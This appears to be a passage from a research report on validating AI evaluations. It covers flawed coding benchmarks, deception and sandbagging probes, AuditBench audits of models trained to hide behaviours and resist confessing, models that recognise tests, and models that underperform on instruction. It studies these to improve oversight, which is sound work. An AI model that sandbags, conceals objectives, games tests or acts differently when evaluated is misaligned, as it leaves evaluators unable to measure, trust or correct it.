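Even honest attempts give misleading scores if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix real software, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after experts reviewed the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

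That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Other errors pushed scores up. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests it had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while experienced engineers marked 249. Models had by then reached a score of 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the successes were on tasks OpenAI considers broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak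 to catch an incomplete fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI took about eighteen months to publish its case against SWE-bench Verified, so checking in public can be slow. But once engineers looked, they could find the faults by reading the problems, the tests and the models' attempts.

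Publishing the tasks also lets the answers into training data. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, which reduces that risk but prevents outsiders from running most of the test. Outsiders can still analyze the published results. For example, Gus Hamilton fitted another kind of curve to METR's data. METR later tried that kind and several others, and found that reasonable alternatives could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent.

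### Repeating a probe result

A team that wants to repeat a probe result needs different information.

| What the team needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's activations on the same text | Outside testers of closed models often can't get them |
| The layer, and the position in the text | In the auditing game, the final-layer probe was useful on Cedar but not on Oak |
| The labeled examples used for training | Different examples may produce a probe that detects something else |
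| The comparison set | Too small a baseline made Maple look suspicious |
| The threshold | In the Volvo example, a cut-off of one half would have rejected even the right answers |

Anyone who has all of this can easily repeat the calculation, and in this narrow sense probe results are more reproducible than task results. A fixed probe gives the same score for the same activations every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, while Mythos Preview can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

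A matching result shows only that the second team did the same calculation. A harder test is whether the team would reach the same conclusion with a probe trained on its own examples. The behavioral equivalent is to measure a model again on new tasks, and METR's estimates changed considerably when it changed only part of its task set. Evaluators shouldn't assume that either kind of evidence would pass the harder test because it passes the easier one.

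For closed models, the biggest difference is access, since outsiders who can only send prompts can attempt a task test but can't run a probe.

### What shared standards could change

Task results are somewhat easier to reproduce in practice, mainly because more people have the necessary access and tools. More importantly, they are easier to dispute. A minister can object that the simulated network had no defenders, and an engineer can object that a test should not have required a particular function name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes skeptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. They didn't need access to either model's weights to argue this. A critic of a probe score would usually need the model's activations even to identify a problem.

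One recorded success is also enough to show that a model has a capability, so the model doesn't have to repeat it. A high probe score is not a record of the model finishing a task.

Shared tools have helped task testing, and they could also help with internal evidence. Inspect lets different teams run tests on the same software. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about the rigor of their evaluations. STREAM so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. METR staff also worked on AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. These efforts are unfinished even for behavioral evidence. METR calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

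A similar standard for probes could require researchers to fix the layer, training examples, comparison set and threshold before they look at the model under test, and to publish all four. A developer that doesn't want to release activations could run an outsider's probe on its own servers and return only the scores.

These measures would make a probe score easier to repeat, but the minister still wouldn't know what the score meant. Researchers would help her more by maintaining a shared collection of models whose hidden skills they already knew, such as password-locked models, and trying every new probe on it. They could then tell her, for example, that a probe had flagged eight of ten models that were hiding a skill and one of ten that weren't. She could question that record much as she would a task result, starting with whether the models in the collection resemble the one she has to decide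 about.

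## How well validated are internal methods?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei hopes that looking inside models will one day let developers "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". Evaluators could use such a method directly in an inability argument. So far, researchers have mostly tested internal methods on other problems, such as recognizing harmful prompts or detecting when a model is lying.

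The hypothetical probe picked out the flawed function in 41 of the 50 hacking exercises. Before a developer could treat that as evidence of a hacking skill, its researchers would need correct labels for the training examples. They would also have to show that the probe works on unfamiliar programs, that it hasn't learned the task by itself, and that the model uses the information the probe detects to attack programs. To compare two models, they would need scores that mean the same thing on both. They should also have tested the method on models whose skills were known to other people but not to them.

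### Labels for things nobody can see

Lies are harder to label than flawed code. A security expert can label a function as flawed by reading it, but an answer is a lie only if the model internally represents it as false, and reading the answer doesn't show that. Evaluators still want lie detectors because one might expose a model that is sandbagging.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a well-known deception probe in 2025. They used what *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes as the standard training data for such probes, statements that a model makes once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. They also used a scenario in which a model plays a trading bot that gets an inside tip, might trade on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information.

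Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such scenarios show a model trying to deceive anyone, because the model may be playing a role. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which the President asks a guard about a security breach that the guard wants to hide. Gemini replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and unblinking eyes. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, but a probe trained on such replies might detect fiction instead of deception.

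In another example, an early version of one test set asked models a multiple-choice question about viruses and added that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. The test counted a wrong answer as deception if the model could otherwise answer correctly. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to obstruct the user. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit it, so Gemma was more likely trying to refuse while following an instruction to reply with a single letter.

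Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack enough clear cases of real deception to find out whether probes trained on such examples will fail on it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a related confusion, in which developers present some probes as deception detectors although the probes effectively learn from their training data to detect lies.

### New kinds of text

A probe can also learn a shortcut when its labels are correct. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, trained classifiers to recognize prompts from users who wanted to do harm. Some harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. The team noticed this because one of the sparse autoencoder features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks.

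After cleaning up the data, the team tested whether sparse autoencoders help a classifier handle unfamiliar text. It trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including trick prompts the classifiers had never seen. The team measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

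An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about twenty features, it was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

The team had expected the opposite because it thought the features would roughly match the model's own concepts, so a classifier using only a few of them would have little chance to pick up accidental cues. Part of the problem is that the autoencoder loses information. When the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activations, AUROC on the new prompts fell by 0.048. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a major advance and gave research on them a lower priority. The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped clean the data used to train the linear probe.

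Sparse autoencoders have done badly on other tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that even adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently help. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features were all known, and the autoencoders recovered 9 percent of those features.

For linear probes, the Google DeepMind result is very good, but people can tell whether a prompt is harmful by reading it. Probes for lies have done much worse. *The Geometry of Lies* summarizes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. One of its seven datasets uses questions about hazardous knowledge, and on these lies two of the three probes failed:

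- A probe trained on the usual honest and deceptive instructions missed them.
- So did a probe that read the activations after the researchers had filled in "No" as the model's answer to whether its last response was deceptive.
- A probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them.

A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect these lies either, because the transcripts don't show what the tested model knows. This is close to the case evaluators worry about, in which a model conceals hazardous knowledge. The only probe that worked was trained on labeled lies of the same kind, which an evaluator with a new model wouldn't normally have.

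One remedy is to use a different probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by only 0.032 with a single general probe, but by 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each kind after the fact. They think an evaluator could do equally well by choosing the probe in advance, but would have to know what kind of deception to expect.

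### What the probe learned by itself

A probe with enough training examples may learn to do the task instead of reading the answer from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train a second probe on random labels and compare the two:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

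To test the hacking probe, researchers could randomly label each function name as flawed or sound, so that every function called "read_input" might count as flawed and every "close_file" as sound. Knowledge of security wouldn't help a probe predict these labels. If the probe learned them anyway, it could have learned the real labels from the names too.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looks bad on this test. It labeled words with their parts of speech at about 94 percent accuracy, but it still reached 74 percent when the researchers assigned each word a random part of speech. They didn't accept that this made the probe poor, since the model's own representations might help with arbitrary labels. A high score on random labels is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove the probe is poor.

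Controls can also rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. The same method could rule out the possibility that the hacking probe succeeds only because flawed functions tend to come last in the file.

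### What the model uses

Researchers test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects by changing that information and checking whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this on a large scale in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

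The researchers make a tiny change to an activation in the middle of the model and calculate how it affects the final layer. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h is the activation, ℓ is the layer the researchers are reading, t is a position in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They multiply an activation by this average and apply the model's usual final step, which gives a ranked list of words. The averaging filters out effects that occur in only one context. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labeled examples.

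In one experiment, researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a passage in Spanish. When asked, the model said that the passage was in French and that the country's currency before the euro was the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model used this representation to answer questions about the language but not to write in it.

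If evaluators erased what the hacking probe detects, the model might stop pointing out flaws when asked but still be able to exploit them. Evaluators would therefore have to test the dangerous task itself.

Interventions can be misleading too. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and describes them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. To complete a sentence about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first represent France and then Paris. Swapping the country changed Qwen's answers, which seemed to confirm that it used this intermediate step, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. "France" and "Paris" have related representations,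 so the first swap may have worked only because it partly changed the answer as well. Anthropic's own experiments are more convincing because swapping the intermediate step had the larger effect in the relevant layers.

### Scores from different models

A probe can have a good AUROC on each of two models without its scores being comparable between them. Suppose the probe scores one model's honest answers between 0.1 and 0.3 and that model's lies between 0.4 and 0.6. On a second model, honest answers score between 0.5 and 0.6 and lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The AUROC is a perfect 1 for both models, because every lie outscores every honest answer from the same model. But a cut-off of 0.35, which works perfectly on the first model, would flag every honest answer from the second as a lie.

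*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a default cut-off of 0.5 to calculate what share of lies a probe catches. On the first invented model, a probe with that cut-off would miss about half of the lies. The baseline also has to suit the model, as the testers in the auditing game found when their probe wrongly made Maple look suspicious. An evaluator could make password-locked copies of the model being tested and set the cut-off on those, though the copies might not resemble a model that had learned to sandbag in some other way.

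### Blind audits

In a blind audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four human teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging for auditing, but it doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed, because the study also used techniques that only need the model's outputs, such as having the model write the user's next message. Four teams and one model are also too few to establish an error rate.

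Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favoring Russia's interests. They taught each behavior either with example conversations or with invented documents that describe it, and then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. That makes

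$$14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$$

models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool was behavioral and raised this to 58.0 percent. It used another AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The table shows the agent's results when it instead got one of five internal tools, averaged over the five.

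| How the researchers taught the behavior | Training against confession | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About one point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Steering a model toward honesty lowered the agent's success rate the most, to 22.3 percent overall. Steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

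Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but were very useful in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. This rose to eight when the agent could see features related to regulation, which led it to ask the model about AI policy. Some behavioral tools did better still, with 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent didn't see the connection and kept asking about puzzles. A tool can therefore detect relevant evidence without improving the audit, which is a good reason to test the whole procedure.

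*AuditBench* is much larger than the earlier games, but every model in it has a planted behavior, so it can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The behaviors are also tendencies, such as flattering people, and detecting a tendency is quite different from detecting a capability, such as designing a pathogen. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a model on one narrow behavior may leave unusually readable traces inside it, which would make the internal tools look better than they are.

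### When a method finds nothing

If an internal method suggests that a model has a dangerous skill, evaluators can try to confirm it by getting the model to do the task. If the method finds nothing, they have no such check, so they need to know its miss rate, which is how often it fails to flag a model that has the skill.

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill. Let m be the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the model has the skill is

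$$P = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that p is 20 percent and f is 10 percent. The value of a clean result then depends entirely on m:

| Miss rate | Chance that the model has the skill after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned nothing, even though the method rarely raises a false alarm. The method could still be useful on other models if it missed less often. Unless someone has measured the miss rate, evaluators can't tell which row applies.

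Researchers need many test models to show that a method has a low miss rate. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one model in twenty, they would have to see it catch 59 out of 59 unrelated models. Even *AuditBench* has only 56, and they are closely related, since they come from one original model and have only 14 behaviors among them.

Miss rates also depend on the model being audited. Averaged over all tools, the *AuditBench* agent missed about 49 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 78 percent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type future models will resemble. An evaluator who relied on the lower figure could badly underestimate the chance of a miss on a model that was better at hiding.

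None of the studies described here provides a miss rate for dangerous capabilities. Liars' Bench comes closest because it includes lies about hazardous knowledge, but the ordinary probes failed on those lies, and a developer would have been wrong to take their low scores as reassurance. Even a good miss rate on those questions wouldn't establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because recognizing a right answer about viruses is only a small part of being able to build one.

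The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in the same commentary that the representations the Jacobian lens finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations. For example, a model tracks the length of a line of text, but the lens doesn't show this unless a task specifically requires the model to reason about it. The lens might also miss a well-practiced hacking skill.

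### Behavior as the standard

Most of these tests use the model's behavior to establish the right answer. Researchers know that a password-locked model has a skill because they have seen it succeed with the password. To confirm that their training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios and counted how often it showed the planted behavior. Researchers also have to infer what a model believes from what it says or does elsewhere before they can call its answer a lie.

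Inferences about what a model believes are uncertain. If a person says there is no food in the house and then walks to the fridge, the action shows that they were lying. A chat model only produces text, so researchers may have two contradictory statements and no action to show which one it believes. The context can also change what the model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to admit that it was Gemini. They think it may have come to believe that it was Qwen, in which case it wasn't lying.

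Researchers can't avoid the problem by training a belief into a model, since they then have to test whether the training worked. They can't rely on the model's written reasoning either. If they label an answer deceptive only when the model writes down a plan to deceive, they will count any silent deception as honesty. A probe might then score very well by detecting the written plans, which people could read without it.

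Checking one internal method against another doesn't fully validate it. Anthropic gave an auditing agent the Jacobian lens and judged some of the agent's findings against reference answers from natural language autoencoders, another method of translating activations into text. Nanda isn't confident that those answers are right. He also expects that the two methods agree partly because both rely on how the model represents words.

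This dependence doesn't make internal methods permanently secondary. Doctors may validate a blood test on patients whose disease they later confirm another way, then use it on people without symptoms. They still depend on the earlier diagnoses to know the test's accuracy, but in a new patient the test can find what an examination would miss. Similarly, researchers could calibrate a probe on locked models, then use it on a model whose skill no prompt had brought out.

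The blood test works because the disease produces the same substance in people with and without symptoms. A probe likewise needs an internal pattern that is present whenever a model has the skill or tells a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that such a pattern may not exist. Their example is a chess program that often wins by discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain nothing that represents them, because its search for good moves can produce each one separately. They don't think language models work quite like that, but the example shows that a regular pattern in behavior needn't have a single internal cause.

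Capabilities are easier to label than lies in one respect. If a model completes a difficult task, researchers can call it capable without knowing what it believed. Models that definitely lack the skill are harder to find, because a model that fails might succeed with better elicitation. Researchers who calibrate an internal method against weak elicitation can therefore mistake its best results for errors. If they counted the invented hacking model as incapable because it solved only ten exercises, they would record the probe's estimate of 41 as a false alarm. If someone later wrote a scaffold that got the model to 25, the probe would turn out to have been partly right.

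### Doubts and progress

Nanda argues more generally against relying on internal methods in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking that a superintelligent system is safe. According to a published abstract of the post, his main reasons are that the methods make errors, that there is no ground truth to compare them with, and that it is hard to prove that deception is absent.

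Nanda still wants evaluators to use both internal and behavioral methods, since a clever enough system could get around behavioral tests too. He thinks people often present interpretability as the only right approach because they judge behavioral methods more harshly than internal ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple, boring and effective. By December 2025 his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), preferred work that it could test on concrete tasks.

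His standard is also stricter than most capability evaluations require. Even if a method could never guarantee that a superintelligence is honest, an evaluator might still use it to decide whether to spend another week eliciting a current model's capabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues' work is the best reason to expect progress. Their lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. Both are close to the skills that evaluators test for. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens found the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety evaluations it found "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected the test without mentioning it.

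The method also needs few prompts and little compute. Nanda reports that ten prompts work almost as well as the original thousand, and his team applied a four-prompt version to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips. Evaluators who have a model's weights could therefore try it routinely.

He is convinced that the lens gives access to a kind of working memory, but he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. It can only name concepts that fit in a single token. In his own replication on Qwen 3.6, the multilingual experiments worked but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because he had made a mistake or because the model was weaker. He recommends the lens for suggesting explanations that an auditor hadn't thought of, and finds it less useful for confirming them. The UK AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about changing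 a model's internal representations while it runs, and judges in its research agenda, *Interpretability*, that no such method has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique.

If the lens indicated that a model knew it was being tested, Nanda would become moderately more confident that the model knew. If that model had scored low on a hacking test, this could be enough reason for an evaluator to disguise the exercises better and run them again.

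## What does a failed elicitation prove?

GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflow flaws in CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skills. (A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets an attacker write data where it doesn't belong.) With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

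*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that evaluations can establish what a model can do but not the limit of what it can do. The 71 percent score showed that the capability was within reach. The 5 percent score was just as accurate, but it measured the model with a poor scaffold, and nobody could tell that from the score. A failure sets no upper bound on a capability because testers have no principled way to know whether they have gotten the best out of a model. A model that is only partly competent at each component of an attack might learn the rest from material in its prompt.

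Barnett and Thiergart are less strict about misuse, where testers only have to be better than attackers at eliciting a model's abilities. They accept that this is possible in principle but don't think current evaluations achieve it. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no tester has found.

Evaluators are right that a failed elicitation can't prove a model lacks a skill, but they understate its value as evidence. If a method usually brings out a skill in models that have it, its failure makes the skill less likely. How much less depends on how often the method fails on models that do have the skill.

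### Why a capable model might fail

The simplest reason is that testers stop too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models ten times the usual token budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and scores rose by about 12 points on average. They found a similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when they raised the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models in the comparison were still improving at 50 million tokens.

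More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, scores barely moved between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, but the success rate rose by 14 points when the researchers let the models submit several answers and counted the best one. A tester who had tried only longer runs would have concluded too early that more effort wouldn't help. Newer models also tend to make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

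For some skills, there are no demonstrations to fine-tune a model on. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that could discover unknown kinds of security flaws. Nobody can write a worked solution for those. Even good human solutions can be the wrong thing to imitate, since a model may do best with a method no person would use, such as hundreds of quick trials.

Testers who lack demonstrations can reward success instead, but only if they can recognize it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and only 9 points when they didn't. A capture-the-flag exercise is easy to grade because the solver either has the hidden string or doesn't. A plan for making a pathogen is much harder to grade because nobody can safely carry it out. A low score on such a task might come from a weak model or from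 graders who don't recognize a good plan.

A model may also recognize that it is taking a test and behave differently. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to look for this. The researchers invent a test of dangerous capabilities, the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". They tell the model that a set of harmless questions belongs to this test, and that models scoring above a ceiling will have the capability removed. They reinforce the story by training the model on invented documents. They count only questions that the same model got right without the story, so they know what it could have scored. Testers usually have no such baseline for a dangerous task, so they can't measure how much a model underperformed.

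Sometimes a model underperforms only on selected tasks. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers could cause this by accident, such as through a shallow attempt to erase dangerous knowledge. A model that writes excellent software but can't spot a simple flaw in code would look suspicious. If it underperformed on all programming, ordinary training would probably correct the problem. Selective underperformance is therefore hardest to notice on unusual tasks, where nobody knows what score to expect.

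*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check from clinical neuropsychology. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a person guessing. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But the paper reports that small models told to underperform favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that aimed for the guessing rate would also pass the check. More capable models might resist the training meant to bring out their skills.

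### What a failure is worth

Take 1,000 invented models, of which 200 have a dangerous skill. Before any test, then, the chance that a given model has it is 20 percent. Suppose elicitation brings out the skill in 90 percent of the models that have it, and never produces a false success. It finds 180 of the 200. The other 820 models fail, and 20 of those have the skill anyway:

$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} = \frac{20}{820} \approx 2.4\%$$

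The failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, but it cuts the probability that the model has it from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. The size of that drop depends on the assumption that elicitation works on 90 percent of models that have the skill. If it worked on only half of them, 100 of the 900 failing models would have the skill, or 11 percent.

Now suppose the testers apply a probe to the 820 models that failed. The probe detects 70 percent of models that have the skill and gives a false alarm on 20 percent of those that don't.

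| Probe result | Models with the skill | Models without it | Chance that a model in this group has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14 | 160 | 8.0% |
| Negative | 6 | 640 | 0.9% |

A positive result more than triples the probability, but 160 of the 174 positives are false. A negative result looks very reassuring. A developer might report that two different methods had found nothing and that the remaining risk was below 1 percent.

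This calculation assumes that the probe detects 70 percent of the 20 models that elicitation missed. The testers know only that it detects 70 percent of all 200, or 140 models. Those 140 could all be among the 180 that elicitation already found. The next table keeps the probe's overall detection rate the same and changes only how many of the 20 it detects.

| Caught by the probe, out of the 20 that elicitation missed | Chance of the skill after a positive result | After a negative result |
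|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 0% |
| 14 | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |

If the probe catches five, its result hardly matters. If it catches none, a negative result slightly raises the probability that the model has the skill, because the probe has removed only harmless models from the group. The developer who reported a risk of 0.9 percent would be wrong by a factor of more than three.

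This overlap is worrying because researchers mostly measure a probe's accuracy on models whose skill someone has managed to elicit. The 70 percent figure therefore comes from models on which elicitation works, but researchers need to know how the probe does on models where elicitation fails. In the auditing game, the probes and the training on other tasks both failed on Oak. Prompting failed on Cedar but the probes did not, so the overlap isn't complete.

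### Facts that models hold but don't produce

A probe can catch what elicitation misses only if models contain something that their outputs don't reveal. There is decent evidence that they do for factual knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' probes beat the best output-based measure by 40 percent on average. In 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent when they counted only the cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 percent.

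Some of this knowledge shows up in a model's outputs when the question is asked differently. Gekhman and colleagues also showed each model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the reply "True". This did better than the other output measures in every comparison, and it largely explains why the gap for Llama was only 14 percent. The study took a lot of resources to run, so it covered only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

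In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage leading up to each fact. If the model could supply the fact, they counted it as stored. They then asked four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might know where Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

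GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that looks accessible only from the inside. If so, part of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found is another case of testers not trying hard enough.

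*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested an even smaller hint, supplying only the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish. On English questions with answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 open models made. A random first token made the models worse, so the improvement depended on supplying the right one. Reasoning could also correct most of the errors that the right token fixed.

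But the tester has to know the answer already. When Sok and colleagues searched for good first characters without using the answer, they gained little, because the models were more confident in their own wrong starts than in the good ones.

Whether hidden knowledge is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether an attacker can check answers. Gekhman and colleagues got 23.7 percent of questions right when the probe chose among a model's 1,000 answers to each question. Someone who could recognize every right answer would have gotten 44.3 percent. A hacker can often recognize a right answer by trying it, because an attack either works or fails. In the invented exercises, an attacker could tell the model that the flaw is in each of the ten functions in turn, and keep whichever attempt reached the hidden string. A terrorist without a laboratory can't test a list of possible protocols this way.

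### A probe that detected the wrong thing

A model that fails to recall facts poses a different problem from one that withholds them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to use internal evidence on an underperforming model. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. It normally got 58.6 percent right, but got 15.6 percent when they instructed it to underperform.

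They had also built probes to detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test. They trained the most useful one by comparing the model's activations when it answered yes and no to a question about whether it was being evaluated. The probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and a random probe gave 0.517, so the probe had picked up more than an obvious quirk of the prompts.

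The researchers then tried to restore the model's performance by changing its activations, either along the direction the probe had found or with selected sparse autoencoder features. For comparison, they added a short text to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use. They measured what share of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{new accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

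| Method | Recovery | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with the best autoencoder feature | 25% | About 26% |
| Adding a short text to the prompt | 83% | About 51% |

The autoencoder result is weaker than it looks. Guessing on the four-option questions gives 25 percent, and the instructed model scored well below that. Anything that kept it from reliably avoiding the right answers could have brought it back to about 25 percent. One of the better features, labeled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text, recovered about 22 percent of the lost accuracy, which also brought the model almost exactly to the guessing rate. Nguyen and colleagues can't tell whether the features changed what the model believed or merely added noise.

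The researchers think steering with the probe failed because the model was underperforming to follow an instruction, not because it was aware of the test. The probe may well have detected something real that had nothing to do with the low score. The prompt worked much better, but the researchers doubt it would work on a more capable model with its own reasons for underperforming, since that model might recognize the prompt's purpose.

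### Knowing the steps and finishing the task

Even a perfect reading of what a model knows wouldn't show that it can finish a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

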